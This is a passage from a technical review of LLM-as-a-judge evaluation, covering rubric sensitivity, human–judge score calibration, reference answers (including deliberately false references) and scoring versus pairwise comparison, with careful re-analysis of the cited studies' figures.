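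So the 16.8% and 32.2% are poor estimates of how often a judge follows a changed criterion, but the judge in this experiment clearly had trouble applying criteria at all. The paper's settings also list a temperature of 1 for every query, which adds random variation. Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, and a current frontier judge might do much better. Testing a newer judge would require exact negations, a human count of faulty pairs and a second run of the original prompt.

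### A clause about rounding

Small changes to a rubric can also matter a great deal. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The judge, phi4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), compared 344 of each model's answers with the correct ones, and software scored the other 62, which were answers to yes-or-no questions. The rubric accepted numbers "within 1%" of the correct value. Pall then ran the judge again with a tolerance of 0.1% and with no rounding allowed.

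The table gives accuracy and rank for five of the models. Tied models share a rank, and the next model's rank is one more than the number of models above it.

| Model | Exact match | Within 0.1% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.80% (1st) | 95.81% (tied 1st) | 93.10% (6th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95.57% (tied 2nd) | 94.58% (6th) | 92.36% (tied 7th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.33% (7th) | 93.60% (7th) | 88.67% (11th) |
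| LLaMA-3-8B | 94.09% (8th) | 92.36% (10th) | 93.60% (4th) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.41% (11th) | 88.92% (11th) | 91.38% (9th) |

Pall reports that seven of the twelve models moved four or more ranks, and that LLaMA-3.3-70B moved seven. But his ranking doesn't skip numbers after a tie, so LLaMA-3.3-70B counts as third under exact matching even though six models did better, five of them tied for second. By the ranks in the table, five models moved four or more places and LLaMA-3.3-70B moved four.

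When the tolerance went from exact to 1%, accuracy fell for eleven of the twelve models, and LLaMA-3.3-70B had 23 fewer answers marked correct. Loosening a tolerance shouldn't lower accuracy, because the looser tolerance accepts every answer that the stricter one does. The judge therefore didn't apply the clause as a tolerance, and the new wording changed its verdicts in some other way.

This makes the result closer to a failed paraphrase test than to evidence about how strict a rubric should be. Phi4-mini was also weak on numbers. In 68 cases where it disagreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash about a numerical answer, Pall's own reading matched phi4-mini's in only 24. Ordinary software can check whether two numbers are within 1% of each other, so that step doesn't need a language model.

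### Criteria for a single case

More specific criteria can help a judge detect differences it would otherwise miss. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) took good medical replies from HealthBench and had GPT-4.1 make one harmful change to each, such as removing a warning sign or adding unsupported reassurance. GPT-4.1 was also the judge. It was shown each original reply and its altered version together, in both orders, and scored each using the rubric.

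The general rubric used the same broad criteria for every conversation, while the other two were specific to each case. GPT-4o wrote one directly from the patient's question. Chen and colleagues built a system to write the other. It searches medical sources, breaks the evidence into separate facts, works out what the patient needs from the reply, and then drafts and checks the criteria. Coverage in the table is the share of the physicians' requirements that the rubric includes.

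| Rubric | Coverage | Good reply scored higher | Tie | Altered reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| General | 4.2% | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Case-specific, by GPT-4o | 40.8% | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Case-specific, from medical sources | 50.2% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% |

The best rubric doubled the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the good reply, but most pairs still tied. Ties are to be expected because a reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, so two replies that meet the same criteria get the same score. If the altered sentence was about when a patient with chest pain should call an ambulance, the two replies would tie unless the rubric had a criterion about that advice, however serious the change.

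GPT-4o's more detailed rubrics covered almost ten times as many of the physicians' requirements as the general rubric, but reduced ties by less than two points. This may be because the requirements often concern parts of the reply that the harmful change didn't alter.

Chen and colleagues also report that the average score gap between good and altered replies was 8.66 points with their rubrics and 4.97 with GPT-4o's. That comparison is less informative because each rubric sets its own weights, from −10 to 10. Doubling every weight would double the gap without helping the judge detect more errors.

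### Judges that are stricter than people

A judge can use sensible criteria and rank answers in the right order, yet still disagree with human graders about what each score level requires. Sunkavalli's essay judges, for example, were about equally good at ranking essays but differed widely in how strictly they scored them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a severe case in September 2026 with ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners that human raters had scored from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The researchers tested Jev with two forms of question.

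In the human scores, 36.3% of the ratings were at level 4 or 5, but no judge put more than 4.2% there. Luna matched the human level on 14.1% of ratings, DeepSeek on 15.0% and Gemini on 29.8%. A human rater matched the other raters on 51.4%. If nearly all of Luna's errors were too low, as the shortage of 4s and 5s suggests, its average was at least about 0.8 levels below the human one.

The judges' average QWK with the human scores was only 0.18. QWK falls when one rater consistently gives lower scores, so this figure doesn't show how well the judges ranked the essays. The judges agreed more with one another, at 0.38. Adding more judges of the same kind is therefore unlikely to correct the overall level of the scores, and the median of several judges wasn't significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the benchmarks.

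Some of the gap comes from how the researchers combined the human ratings. They averaged the raters' scores and rounded halves up, and 46.8% of the ELLIPSE averages were exactly halfway between two levels. If one rater gives a 3 and another a 4, the human score becomes a 4, and a judge that gives a 3 counts as wrong despite agreeing with one of the raters. Rounding down instead would lower the average human score by almost half a level, which is not enough to explain the full gap of 0.8 levels.

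The researchers suspect that the raters also followed conventions that the judges' rubric left out. For example, the rubric's top level for grammar used the term "native-like". A judge that takes this literally will almost never give a learner a 5, while a rater who grades learners for a living may give the best of them a 5. The researchers present this explanation as exploratory and propose testing it with a sample essay for each level and a grammar scale that names observable features.

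Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, received the same criterion texts, and its better version matched the human level on 51.0% of ELLIPSE ratings, about as often as a human rater. So the rubric didn't make every judge strict, which complicates the explanation. The Decider may have learned from its training data how people use such scales, but the researchers consider its result unexplained.

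Jev and the three language models scored below the human raters on six of the seven benchmarks with ordered levels, and this remained true with more reasoning and with each company's more expensive model. Language models aren't always strict, though, since Gemma 3 12B was somewhat too generous with the GRE practice essays.

If some human scores are available, an evaluator can easily correct a consistent gap by adding the average difference to the judge's scores, or by using a fuller calibration like the one in RULERS.

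### An answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

Correcting a judge towards human scores assumes that the human graders agree about what the rubric means. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case where they did not, in a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All had the question, the official answer and the official grading rules.

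One candidate reached the right conclusion about whether a director's act bound the company but didn't cite the section of the law that settles the question. The examiners scored this answer 1, 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro scored it 5.5, 6 and 5.5.

This could happen because the grading rules don't specify how to rate the reasoning in an answer that omits the decisive section. For a correct conclusion, they allow 0 to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. All three models mentioned the omission in their explanations, but they and the examiners disagreed about how much it mattered.

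Three answers to this question had the same omission, and they caused most of the disagreement among the examiners. Krippendorff's alpha over all 15 answers was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. Without those three answers, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The sample is very small, and the 95% interval for the examiners' 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71, but the cause of the disagreement is unusually easy to see.

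Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the majority reading, but the scores look more like a compromise between the two readings. The researchers count 22 of the 26 models as scoring in or near the range of the two lenient examiners on the disputed answers, and none as consistently matching the strict one. However, "near" includes averages as low as 5, and on the answer above, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all chose "acceptable", a category that none of the examiners used.

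A compromise score can look more accurate than it is. The three examiners' average for this answer was 5.33, and the three models' average was 5.67. In a benchmark that treated the average human score as correct, the models' average would be off by only a third of a point, even though the examiners' own scores differed by as much as seven points.

The grading rules don't cover such a case, so neither a stronger judge nor a correction for strictness can settle it. The examiners would have to decide how much the omission should lower the score and add a rule, for example that an answer without the decisive section can score at most 2. Researchers could then rescore the three answers and check whether the judges follow the new rule.

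## What a reference answer adds and what it distorts

The examiners and judges in the Thai bar exam all had the official answer, but it didn't specify how much to deduct for leaving out the decisive section of the law. A reference answer in a grading prompt can supply facts that the judge may lack and show what an answer with a given score looks like. In the bread example, the reference supplies the fact that gluten traps the gas. If the prompt marks that reference as a 5, it also shows roughly how much detail a 5 contains. But a single example can't show which details are essential. The judge could require every 5 to mention gluten, or could treat the reference as more detailed than a 5 needs to be.

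### Facts the judge lacks

The best-known evidence for references comes from the 2023 MT-Bench paper. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 make 20 judgments on answers to ten math questions with each of three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 got 14 of the 20 wrong. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, it got six wrong. With reference-guided grading, where the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written in a separate call, it got three wrong.

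The drop from 14 errors to three is too large to be explained by chance, although the difference between six and three could easily be luck. The test supports the explanation that the wrong answers had misled GPT-4, since the reference contained nothing GPT-4 couldn't work out itself. The test doesn't show how a reference changes a numerical score, because GPT-4 was comparing pairs of answers.

In the same year, Kim, Shin and colleagues tested which parts of the training data mattered most for Prometheus, their open judge. Leaving out the reference answers lowered its performance most, which fits their argument that a judge with a reference doesn't need to solve the task itself.

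A judge that can't solve a problem needs a reference answer from another source. *No Free Labels* (2025) examines such cases using 1,200 model responses that people labeled for correctness, including responses to a new set of finance questions. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a third-party summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and good human-written references greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

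An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions in a benchmark, and it correctly grades 95% of the responses to those questions but only 60% of the responses to the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%, even though its grades on the questions it can't answer are only a little better than guesses.

Checking an answer against a reference is often much easier than answering the question. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models could accurately judge answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly, once they had the reference. The case for references is strongest when the question has one right answer, the evaluator knows it, and the judge may not.

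### What a good answer looks like

Many requests have no single right answer. A reference summary of an article, for example, is one of many good summaries, so a judge can't use it as an answer key. It may still help the judge set a standard. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts without references, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to how strong most responses seem in isolation.

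*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) tested references on this kind of open-ended request. In the main experiment, eleven open models chose the better of two answers, using pairs from five collections with human verdicts. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral and GLM-4 families. GPT-4o wrote the references. The researchers ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the results.

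They also compared prompts that tell the judge how to use the reference. The earlier prompts came from the benchmarks LLMBar and HREF, and one of them gave little guidance. The new prompt, RefEval, tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to consider how closely each answer matches the reference's quality. The table shows the share of pairs on which the judges agreed with people.

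| Prompt | Without a reference | With a reference from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The reference added about two points with the older prompts and 5.4 with the new one, so most of its value depended on the accompanying instructions. The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points is RefEval's improvement over the LLMBar prompt without a reference. About 1.4 points of that gain come from better prompt wording rather than from the reference.

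Weaker judges gained most from a reference answer. With the new wording, it raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%. The paper says RefEval significantly improved on the versions without a reference for every judge, but in its own figures Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better without one, at 83.3% compared with 82.4%.

A smaller test in the paper used single-answer scoring. Each judge rated the two answers separately from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. With a reference, the average accuracy of the eleven open judges rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and that of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%. The prompts with and without a reference also differed in other wording, so the reference may not account for all of the improvement. The test checks only which answer scored higher, so it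 can't show whether a reference brought the scores closer to the right level.

The references in these tests probably did more than supply facts. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, the judge, references written by much smaller models. Its accuracy rose from 80.3% without references to 85.0% with references from a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and 83.4% with references from Tulu 2 7B. References from a 7-billion-parameter model seldom contain facts that a 70-billion-parameter model lacks. More likely, even a mediocre example directs the judge to what the instruction asked for, although the extra guidance in the RefEval prompt may also have helped.

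Better references should help more, so the researchers had people correct some of the references GPT-4o wrote for a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 1.9 points for GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B. The result for GPT-4o as a judge is unclear. The paper reports a rise from 86.8% to 88.4%, but its full results for what appears to be the same test list 88.9% with the uncorrected references. If 88.9% is right, the corrections did not help GPT-4o.

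The gains carried over to training. Shi and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate references written by DeepSeek-V3, then had the model judge its own answers and trained it on those judgments. The version that judged with references scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, and the version that judged without them scored 67.5. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 58.7 and 53.8. Both benchmarks use another language model as the judge, so part of the gain could come from a style that such judges score highly.

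All the judges in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. The small gains for the stronger judges suggest that a current frontier judge would benefit little from a model-written reference on ordinary requests. It could still need a reference for facts it has no access to, such as a company's refund policy.

### References with a score attached

Li, Dou and colleagues measured how a reference answer changes single scores in the 2025 experiment that also reordered and relabeled the rubric's levels. Adding a reference marked 5 to a prompt without one changed between 35.4% and 48.6% of scores, depending on the judge and benchmark. For GPT-4o, it changed about 46% of scores on both BiGGen Bench and FLASK, roughly twice as many as listing the levels in descending order did. Qwen3 8B was an exception on BiGGen Bench, where the reference changed fewer of its scores (36%) than descending order did.

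Li, Dou and colleagues class all of these changes as scoring bias, but a reference, unlike a new order, gives the judge new information. A judge that gives the bread answer a 4 on its own, then a 3 after seeing a reference that mentions gluten, may be correcting a mistake. The flip rate counts both corrections and errors, so only a comparison with human scores can show which are more common.

GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with human scores when it was given a reference answer marked 5. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.567 to 0.605 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.553 to 0.634 on FLASK. The figures with a reference come from a majority vote over three runs and the others from a single run, which may account for a little of the difference. The researchers report that a reference marked 5 gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both benchmarks, and they recommend using one whenever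 it is available.

MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench can't add to this evidence, because the researchers say they produced the GPT-4.1 scores used as the standard there with a prompt that included a reference answer marked 5. Any judge given a similar prompt would tend to agree with those scores, whether or not the reference made it more accurate. Li, Dou and colleagues avoided this problem by testing references only on the two benchmarks with human scores.

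The researchers then tried references marked 1, 2, 3 and 4. The benchmarks supplied only top answers, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing weaker answers to fit each level's description and checking the fit. Each prompt contained one reference. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 8B tended to give scores close to that reference's mark.

The graded answers were the same each time, so their quality can't explain the shift. The score beside the reference may have acted as an anchor, but the reference text changed too and could also have caused the shift. A judge given a poor reference answer marked 2 may respond to its similarities to the graded answer and miss the differences.

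Li, Dou and colleagues saw no such distortion with references marked 5, and they describe the judges' behavior in that case as more rational. A pull towards the top may have been harder to see, though, because DeepSeek-V3 already gave a 5 to more than half of the answers without a reference.

An experimenter could separate the effect of a reference's score from the effect of its text by marking the same good reference 5 in some prompts and 3 in others. Scores for good answers would be hard to interpret, because a judge could reasonably conclude that the prompt with the 3 sets a higher standard. Scores for poor answers would be more informative. If the good reference earns only a 3, a much worse answer deserves a 1, so a judge that uses the reference as a standard should lower the poor answer's score. A judge that merely moves its scores towards the reference's score would raise the poor answer's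 score towards 3.

Giving the judge examples for every level, as Zhang and colleagues did with the clock drawings, should also make the judge less likely to favor any one score.

### When the reference is wrong

A reference can supply facts only if the judge accepts them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026) by giving judges false references. They used short factual questions from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (facts about people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). The thirteen judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, three Llama 3 models and seven Qwen models. Each judge ran at temperature 0 and returned a verdict of correct or incorrect, not a score.

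For each question, the researchers replaced the true reference with a false one. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same collection, such as one person's name for another. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, which the researchers kept only if none of the thirteen judges judged it true. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

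This gives four combinations for every question. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the true reference is Shere Khan and the false one is Bing Russell, an actor. A judge that follows whichever reference it gets should accept "Shere Khan" with the true reference and "Bing Russell" with the false one, and reject the other two combinations. If *a* is the reference, *b* is the answer, and *o* and *s* stand for the original and swapped versions, the judge's accuracy with reference *a* is

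$$\mathrm{ACC}^{a}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{b\in\{o,s\}}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the verdict on question } i \text{ matches the rule}\right]$$

where *N* is the number of questions and the rule is to accept the answer only when *a* = *b*. The drop from ACC*ᵒ* to ACC*ˢ* measures how much the false references disrupt the judge.

The next table breaks down the results for random swaps on NQ-Open. Each figure is the share of verdicts that follow the rule.

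| Judge | True reference, true answer | True reference, false answer | False reference, true answer | False reference, matching false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4% | 95.7% | 74.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.9% | 98.1% | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 98.1% | 83.6% | 98.2% |

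Most of the failures are in the last column. GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that agreed with a false reference, although matching two names takes no special knowledge. On SciQ, it rejected 86% of them, and its overall accuracy with random false references was 49.8%, about the same as the 50% a judge would get by rejecting every answer.

The paper says that all the judges' accuracy dropped substantially, but GPT-5's fell by at most 2.8 points across the four collections and both kinds of swap, while GPT-4o's fell by 8.4 to 48.7. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B also did far better than the ordinary version of the same size. The paper's conclusion that the weakness doesn't go away as judges improve therefore holds as the older models get larger, but not for GPT-5, the most capable judge tested.

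The reasoning versions of Qwen made a different error. On SciQ, the 4-billion-parameter version accepted 93% of the false answers that matched a random false reference, as the rule requires. But it also accepted 76% of the true answers, even though they contradicted that reference. It apparently counted an answer as correct if either the reference or its own knowledge supported it.

### Why the judges ignored it

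Lee, Hwang and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' own knowledge, and several of their results support this. In the most direct test, they took questions on which a judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The judge's accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference, so the judges could follow a replacement reference that matched their own answer.

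Judges also did worse when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. One such reference claimed that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man. The drop was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be sure about.

Random swaps disrupted the judges more than plausible ones. With plausible swaps on NQ-Open, GPT-4o accepted 71% of the answers that matched the false reference, compared with 27% with random swaps. A plausible error may conflict less with what the model learned in training. An absurd one, such as "Bing Russell", may also lead the judge to treat the prompt as containing a mistake.

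Telling GPT-4o more clearly to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy under random swaps by 30% to 40%. On NQ-Open, for instance, the drop shrank from 37.3 points to 22.5. Having GPT-4o reason in writing before its verdict reduced the drop under plausible swaps but increased it under random swaps on SciQ, from 48.7 points to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which written reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference with knowledge from its training.

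### Whether a judge should obey a false reference

A judge that rejects "Bing Russell" makes an error under this experiment's rule, even though the rejection is right by the ordinary meaning of "correct". Which standard matters depends on why the evaluator supplied the reference.

Sometimes the reference is the only authority. A company may want to check whether an assistant gives the refund period in the company's policy, regardless of what other companies offer. A reference may also be more recent than the judge's training data, and a judge that relies on last year's champion instead will mark up-to-date answers wrong. In both cases the judge is wrong to override the reference, and confidence in its own answer makes the problem worse.

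References also contain errors. If a science benchmark has the wrong answer to a question, a judge that follows it exactly will mark down every model that gets the question right. A judge that overrides the reference scores those models more accurately, but the score then measures agreement with the judge's own answer, and the evaluator may never find out that the reference was ignored.

When a judge and a reference disagree, their error rates show which is more likely to be right. Suppose the reference is wrong on a share *e* of questions and the judge on a share *j*, and that their errors are independent. The odds that the reference is right and the judge wrong, instead of the reverse, are

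$$\frac{(1-e)\,j}{e\,(1-j)}$$

If 2% of the references are wrong and the judge gets 30% of the questions wrong, the reference is 21 times as likely as the judge to be right when the two disagree. If the judge also gets only 2% wrong, they are equally likely to be right. If 5% of the references are wrong and the judge still gets 2% wrong, the judge is about 2.6 times as likely as the reference to be right.

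Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to override a reference. Disagreement is also common. GPT-5's answers differed from the original references on 351 of 1,000 NQ-Open questions, slightly more than GPT-4o's did. This probably reflects old or narrow references as much as GPT-5's accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the word for the separation of church and state, the reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

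An evaluator can avoid the choice by asking the judge to report separately whether the answer agrees with the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. People could then check the flagged questions. The reference would decide the score in the meantime, and people would notice a faulty one after the judge had flagged it a few times.

### References the judge writes itself

Writing good references takes time, so evaluators often have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as the reference, as Zheng and colleagues did with the math questions. If the judge's own answer is wrong, this makes matters worse. Take a judge that follows its reference exactly, and suppose that 60% of the answers it grades are correct. When its reference is right, all its verdicts are right. When its reference is wrong, it rejects every correct answer and also accepts wrong answers that contain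 the same mistake. If 30% of the wrong answers do, it reaches the right verdict on only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of answers. For a judge that can solve a share *p* of the questions, overall accuracy is

$$p+0.28\,(1-p)$$

This gives an accuracy of 93% for a judge that solves 90% of the questions and 64% for one that solves half. If the judge would be 75% accurate without a reference, writing its own reference helps only when it can solve more than about 65% of the questions. The threshold is higher if models tend to make the same mistakes, because the judge would then accept more wrong answers.

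The assumption that a judge follows its own wrong answer is realistic. In the swapped-reference experiment, when a false reference matched a judge's own belief, the judge applied it about as reliably as the original. Judges rejected other false references, but they had no reason to doubt one that repeated their own mistake.

On open-ended requests, references that judges write themselves have made little difference on average. The eleven judges in the work by Shi and colleagues agreed with people on 72.3% of pairs using the LLMBar prompt and on 73.3% when they first wrote their own reference. Agreement rose by five points on the deliberately misleading pairs but fell by about one point on MT-Bench and on a set of summaries. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 86.9% to 86.3%. The researchers didn't sort the pairs by the quality of the judge's own answer, so we can't tell from these figures whether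 bad references caused the losses.

With the same prompt, references from GPT-4o raised the open judges' average only to 74.0%. So for these judges, explaining how to use the reference helped more than improving it. The source of the reference should matter far more on questions with one right answer, because an error in the reference can reverse the verdict.

### Correct answers that differ from the reference

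Even a perfect reference shows only one way to answer. A reply that explains how baking soda and buttermilk make soda bread rise is a good answer to the bread question, but it shares almost nothing with a reference about yeast and gluten. A judge that treats the reference as a list of requirements will mark the reply down.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about legislation, shows how this can affect a benchmark. Two of the researchers used the official answers and the relevant legal texts to check an automated judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The table gives each group's share of all answers.

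| | Correct according to people | Incorrect according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the judge | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect according to the judge | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, and nearly all its errors were rejections of answers that people considered correct. It rejected 15% of these and accepted only 3% of the answers that people considered incorrect. GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% by the human verdicts and 62.1% by the judge's. The paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

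Essay grading shows a similar pattern. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), people and an automated grader marked 989 answers by 23 models to essay questions for the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. The automated grader, which had the answer key, gave the same mark as people on about 70% of the questions but gave most models lower marks overall. The researchers suspect the key was partly responsible, because its answers were generally shorter than the models'. They also suspect their prompt, which told the grader to be strict and follow the grading details exactly.

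Much of the difficulty is in deciding how much credit a partial match deserves. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had judges label 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. On its strict measure, agreement with a human annotator was 54.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 68.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as a match, the two judges were almost level, at 84.4% and 83.9%. Both could recognize an answer that was at least partly right, but the stronger judge was better at deciding whether a missing detail mattered, which the reference alone doesn't determine.

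A reference can also distract a judge from better evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (October 2026) had three judges flag errors in generated text, without scoring it, and varied what the judges could see. For news summaries, showing the judges the original article increased the share of flagged errors that were real. Placing a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. With the reference alone, a judge did no better than with neither text.

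A likely reason is that a reference summary leaves out most of the article. If the answer mentions a true detail that the reference omits, the judge may mark it as invented. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer. For summaries, they conclude that a judge needs the original article rather than another summary of it.

Some prompts encourage the problem. RefEval tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This instruction makes sense when the reference is a complete answer and padding is a common fault, but it would also penalize a useful warning that the reference's writer didn't think of.

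Several references can cover more of the acceptable answers than one can. Shi and colleagues had the judges decide separately with each of several models' references, then took a majority vote. On four of their five collections, this raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references into one prompt worked less well, with accuracy of 76.2% when the instruction was to judge overall similarity to the set and 74.8% when it was to judge the closest match to any one reference. The gain from voting is small for the number of extra calls, and references from different models may all take the same approach.

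Evaluators can check how a judge uses a reference by giving it answers whose quality they already know. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three open judges (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6 35B and DeepSeek V4 Flash) grade each essay with the reference solution in the prompt, and takes the median score. For every case, the researchers also submit three controls: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The reference solution should score near the top. A high score for the solution to another case would mean the judge rewards legal style regardless of content, and a high score for the repeated facts would mean it gives credit to answers that contain no analysis.

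None of those controls tests whether the judge accepts a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference. To test this, an evaluator could ask a second expert to write a full-mark solution without seeing the reference. If other experts consider the two equally good, but the judge gives the reference a 95 and the second solution a 70, the 25-point gap measures the judge's penalty for differing from the reference.

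## Scoring one answer against comparing two

Scales, rubrics and reference answers help a judge turn its assessment of an answer into a number, which pairwise comparison doesn't require. Comparisons also rarely end in a tie, whereas the scoring judge in the earlier example gave both answers the same score in 44% of pairs. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which pools comparisons from several judges, describes comparison as more stable than absolute scoring and closer to human judgment. The evidence supports this for some kinds of answers but not for others.

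### Agreement on MT-Bench

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge six models' MT-Bench answers under both protocols, then compared its verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. They counted equal scores as ties, along with comparisons whose verdict changed when the order of the answers changed. The table shows the agreement for the first turn of each question. Random guessing would produce 33% agreement with ties included and 50% without them.

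| | All votes, including ties | Votes where both sides picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's comparisons and GPT-4's scores | 70% | 97% |
| GPT-4's comparisons and people | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4's scores and people | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |

When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the person equally often whether it scored each answer alone or compared the two. When ties were counted, agreement was six percentage points higher with comparisons. The published vote counts account for about five of those points, because GPT-4 and the person both picked a winner in 64% of votes with comparisons but only 58% with scores.

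However, the two 85% figures cover different pairs. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. If GPT-4 gave equal scores mainly on close pairs, the remaining pairs were easier, and the 85% for scores slightly overstates how well scoring agrees with people.

### Judges that can't use the scale

In 2023, Liusie and colleagues found a much larger advantage for comparison when they used small open models to rank the 16 summaries of each SummEval article. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with expert scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

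| Judge | Printed score | Probability-weighted score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 3B | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| FlanT5 11B | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The printed scores were nearly useless, but they came from a very simple prompt and were sampled only once, at a temperature of 1. The weighted scores, which also used a more detailed prompt, closed the gap between scoring and comparing for Llama 2 7B and most of that gap for Llama 2 13B. The two FlanT5 models still did much better with comparisons.

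Comparison also used more calls, since each summary took part in 30 comparisons, but this probably explains little of its advantage. On coherence, FlanT5 3B ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly using only the two comparisons of each pair, and 70.9% using all 240 comparisons for the article. ChatGPT's printed scores had an average correlation of 0.43, about the same as FlanT5 3B's comparisons, so the small models' trouble was mainly with the scale.

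A much stronger judge can still lose information when it scores answers one at a time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of the pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared the two directly.

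GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favored one. When it compared these answers directly, it picked the favored one 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences in reference score to 94.1% for the largest. So GPT-5 could tell apart many answers that it had scored the same. The reference scores came from an earlier data release, and Landesberg did not check them against human votes.

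Averaging several scores is another way to break ties. In a pilot with 500 prompts and four answers to each, averaging five scores per answer cut the rate of ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Ordinary answers and misleading ones

In 2024, Jeong and colleagues tested single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison on ordinary answers and on answers designed to mislead. On MT-Bench, comparisons agreed with people on 60.7% to 69.4% of pairs, depending on the judge, while scores agreed on 51.6% to 61.7%. The researchers used printed scores on this benchmark, so ties could account for much of the difference.

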